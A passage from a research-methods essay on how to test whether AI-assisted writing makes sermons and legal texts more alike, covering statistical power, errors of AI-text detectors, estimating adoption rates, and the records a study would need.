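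Showing resilience takes at least as long as showing a decline. If diversity were perfectly stable, it would take about eight and a half years of monthly measurements with independent random variation of 10% to have an 80% chance of passing the test with a limit of 1%. With autocorrelation of 0.5, it would take about twelve years. ChatGPT hasn't been out long enough for anyone to have done this with a single series that noisy. Combining many passages or courts would reduce the time needed, as long as the same events didn't disturb all of them at once.

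Difference-in-differences studies are open to a similar mistake. Researchers often support the assumption of parallel trends by reporting that the groups' earlier trends did not differ significantly, which may only mean that the researchers had little data. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) describes tests that instead require strong evidence that any earlier difference was small. It calls these tests an improvement, but warns that passing one doesn't guarantee a valid confidence interval for the effect.

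### Errors in recording who used AI

Several of the predictions depend on knowing which texts are AI-assisted, but detection software is unreliable. Kosch and colleagues review evidence that trained detectors work poorly on text from models they were not trained on, that simple edits can defeat them, and that they wrongly flag people who write in less common varieties of English. OpenAI withdrew its own detector because of low accuracy.

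Suppose that 300 of 1,000 sermons are AI-assisted. A detector correctly flags 180 of them and wrongly flags 35 of the 700 unaided ones. The flagged group is then 84% assisted and the unflagged group 15% assisted. With the invented similarities from before, flagged sermons would be 0.041 more alike than unflagged ones, although the true difference between assisted and unaided sermons is 0.06. Random errors like these make an effect look smaller, so they make a false finding of resilience more likely.

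Detector errors that follow a pattern can bias the result in either direction. If the detector mostly flags pastors who preach in a second language, and those pastors trained at the same few seminaries, their sermons may be alike for reasons unrelated to AI.

Estimating the share of AI-assisted sermons in a pool is easier than identifying them one by one. If the detector flags a share *f* of all sermons, and researchers know from tests that it catches a share *c* of assisted texts and wrongly flags a share *w* of unaided ones, then

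$$a = \frac{f - w}{c - w}$$

In the example, a flagged share of 21.5% gives the correct adoption rate of 30%. But the detector's test results go out of date. If pastors moved to a new model and the detector caught only 40% of its output, it would flag 15.5% of the sermons. A researcher who still assumed 60% would calculate that adoption had dropped to 19%, when it had not changed. Lists of telltale words also go out of date. Kosch and colleagues found that 11 of 17 published marker words had at least doubled in CHI papers by 2024, but only six still showed a doubling in 2026.

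Asking authors whether they used AI avoids some of these problems but introduces others. Kosch and colleagues note that scholars rarely acknowledge AI help in print, even though the change in vocabulary suggests that many use it. Some authors may not know that AI was used, because a judge's clerk or a publisher's copyeditor can run a draft through a chatbot without mentioning it. Researchers therefore need to ask staff as well.

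Even a perfect detector of AI text would miss pastors who use AI only for research. Take Barna's figures of 24% for writing or editing sermons and 36% for research, and suppose that half of those who write with AI also use it for research. Among 100 pastors, 12 of the 24 who write with AI would also use it for research, as would 24 of the other 76. Suppose also that research with a chatbot makes a pastor 40 percentage points more likely to preach charity, while editing has no effect on readings. Sorting the pastors with a perfect detector would give one group in which 50% use AI for research and another in which 32% do, and the share preaching charity would differ between the groups by only about 7 points.

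Chat logs from pastors who agree to share them would be the best record of how they use chatbots for research. A short weekly question about whether the pastor asked a chatbot what the passage means would be cheaper, and researchers could check the answers against the logs of a small group. They can also compare people who had access to a tool with people who didn't, as the study of Change.org did, without needing to know who used it.

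### The minimum dataset

A study that could separate the two outcomes would need six things:

- A frozen archive from before late 2022. Churches delete old recordings and courts correct old opinions, so researchers should store their own copies, keep the original audio and let nobody alter either. The archive should cover at least ten years if it has to establish a trend.
- Matched source texts. Every pool should contain readings of the same passage or the same clause, and the study should cover several of each, including obscure ones for which preachers have few stock lessons to fall back on.
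- Author identities. Researchers need a permanent code for each author, with dates and places of training, to follow individuals and tell changed minds from new arrivals. They don't need to publish names.
- Dated access to tools. For each author, the record should include when a tool first became available, which model it used, and whether the author asked it for interpretations or only for edits.
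- Coded readings. At least a sample from every period needs blind coding by two people, and if a new reading forces a change to the codebook, they have to recode the older texts too.
- Some unassisted writing by people who use AI and people who don't.

The frozen archive is urgent because nobody can create it later. Records of tool access are nearly as urgent, since people forget when they started using a chatbot and for what. Coding can wait for years, provided the texts survive.

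Existing archives are less likely to contain unassisted writing than any of the other data. Researchers could ask a few hundred pastors to spend an hour each year writing by hand about what two short passages mean, with a Bible but no computer or commentary. One passage should be familiar enough that the pastors have probably preached on it, perhaps with a chatbot's help. The other should be one that few have preached on.

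If heavy users' answers became more alike only on the familiar passage, they would probably be repeating readings they had already picked up. If their answers also became more alike on the unfamiliar passage, AI might have changed how they interpret a text they have never asked it about. The exercise should begin with pastors who haven't yet adopted AI, so that each pastor's first answers can serve as a baseline. That group is shrinking, and a growing share of those who remain have decided against AI.
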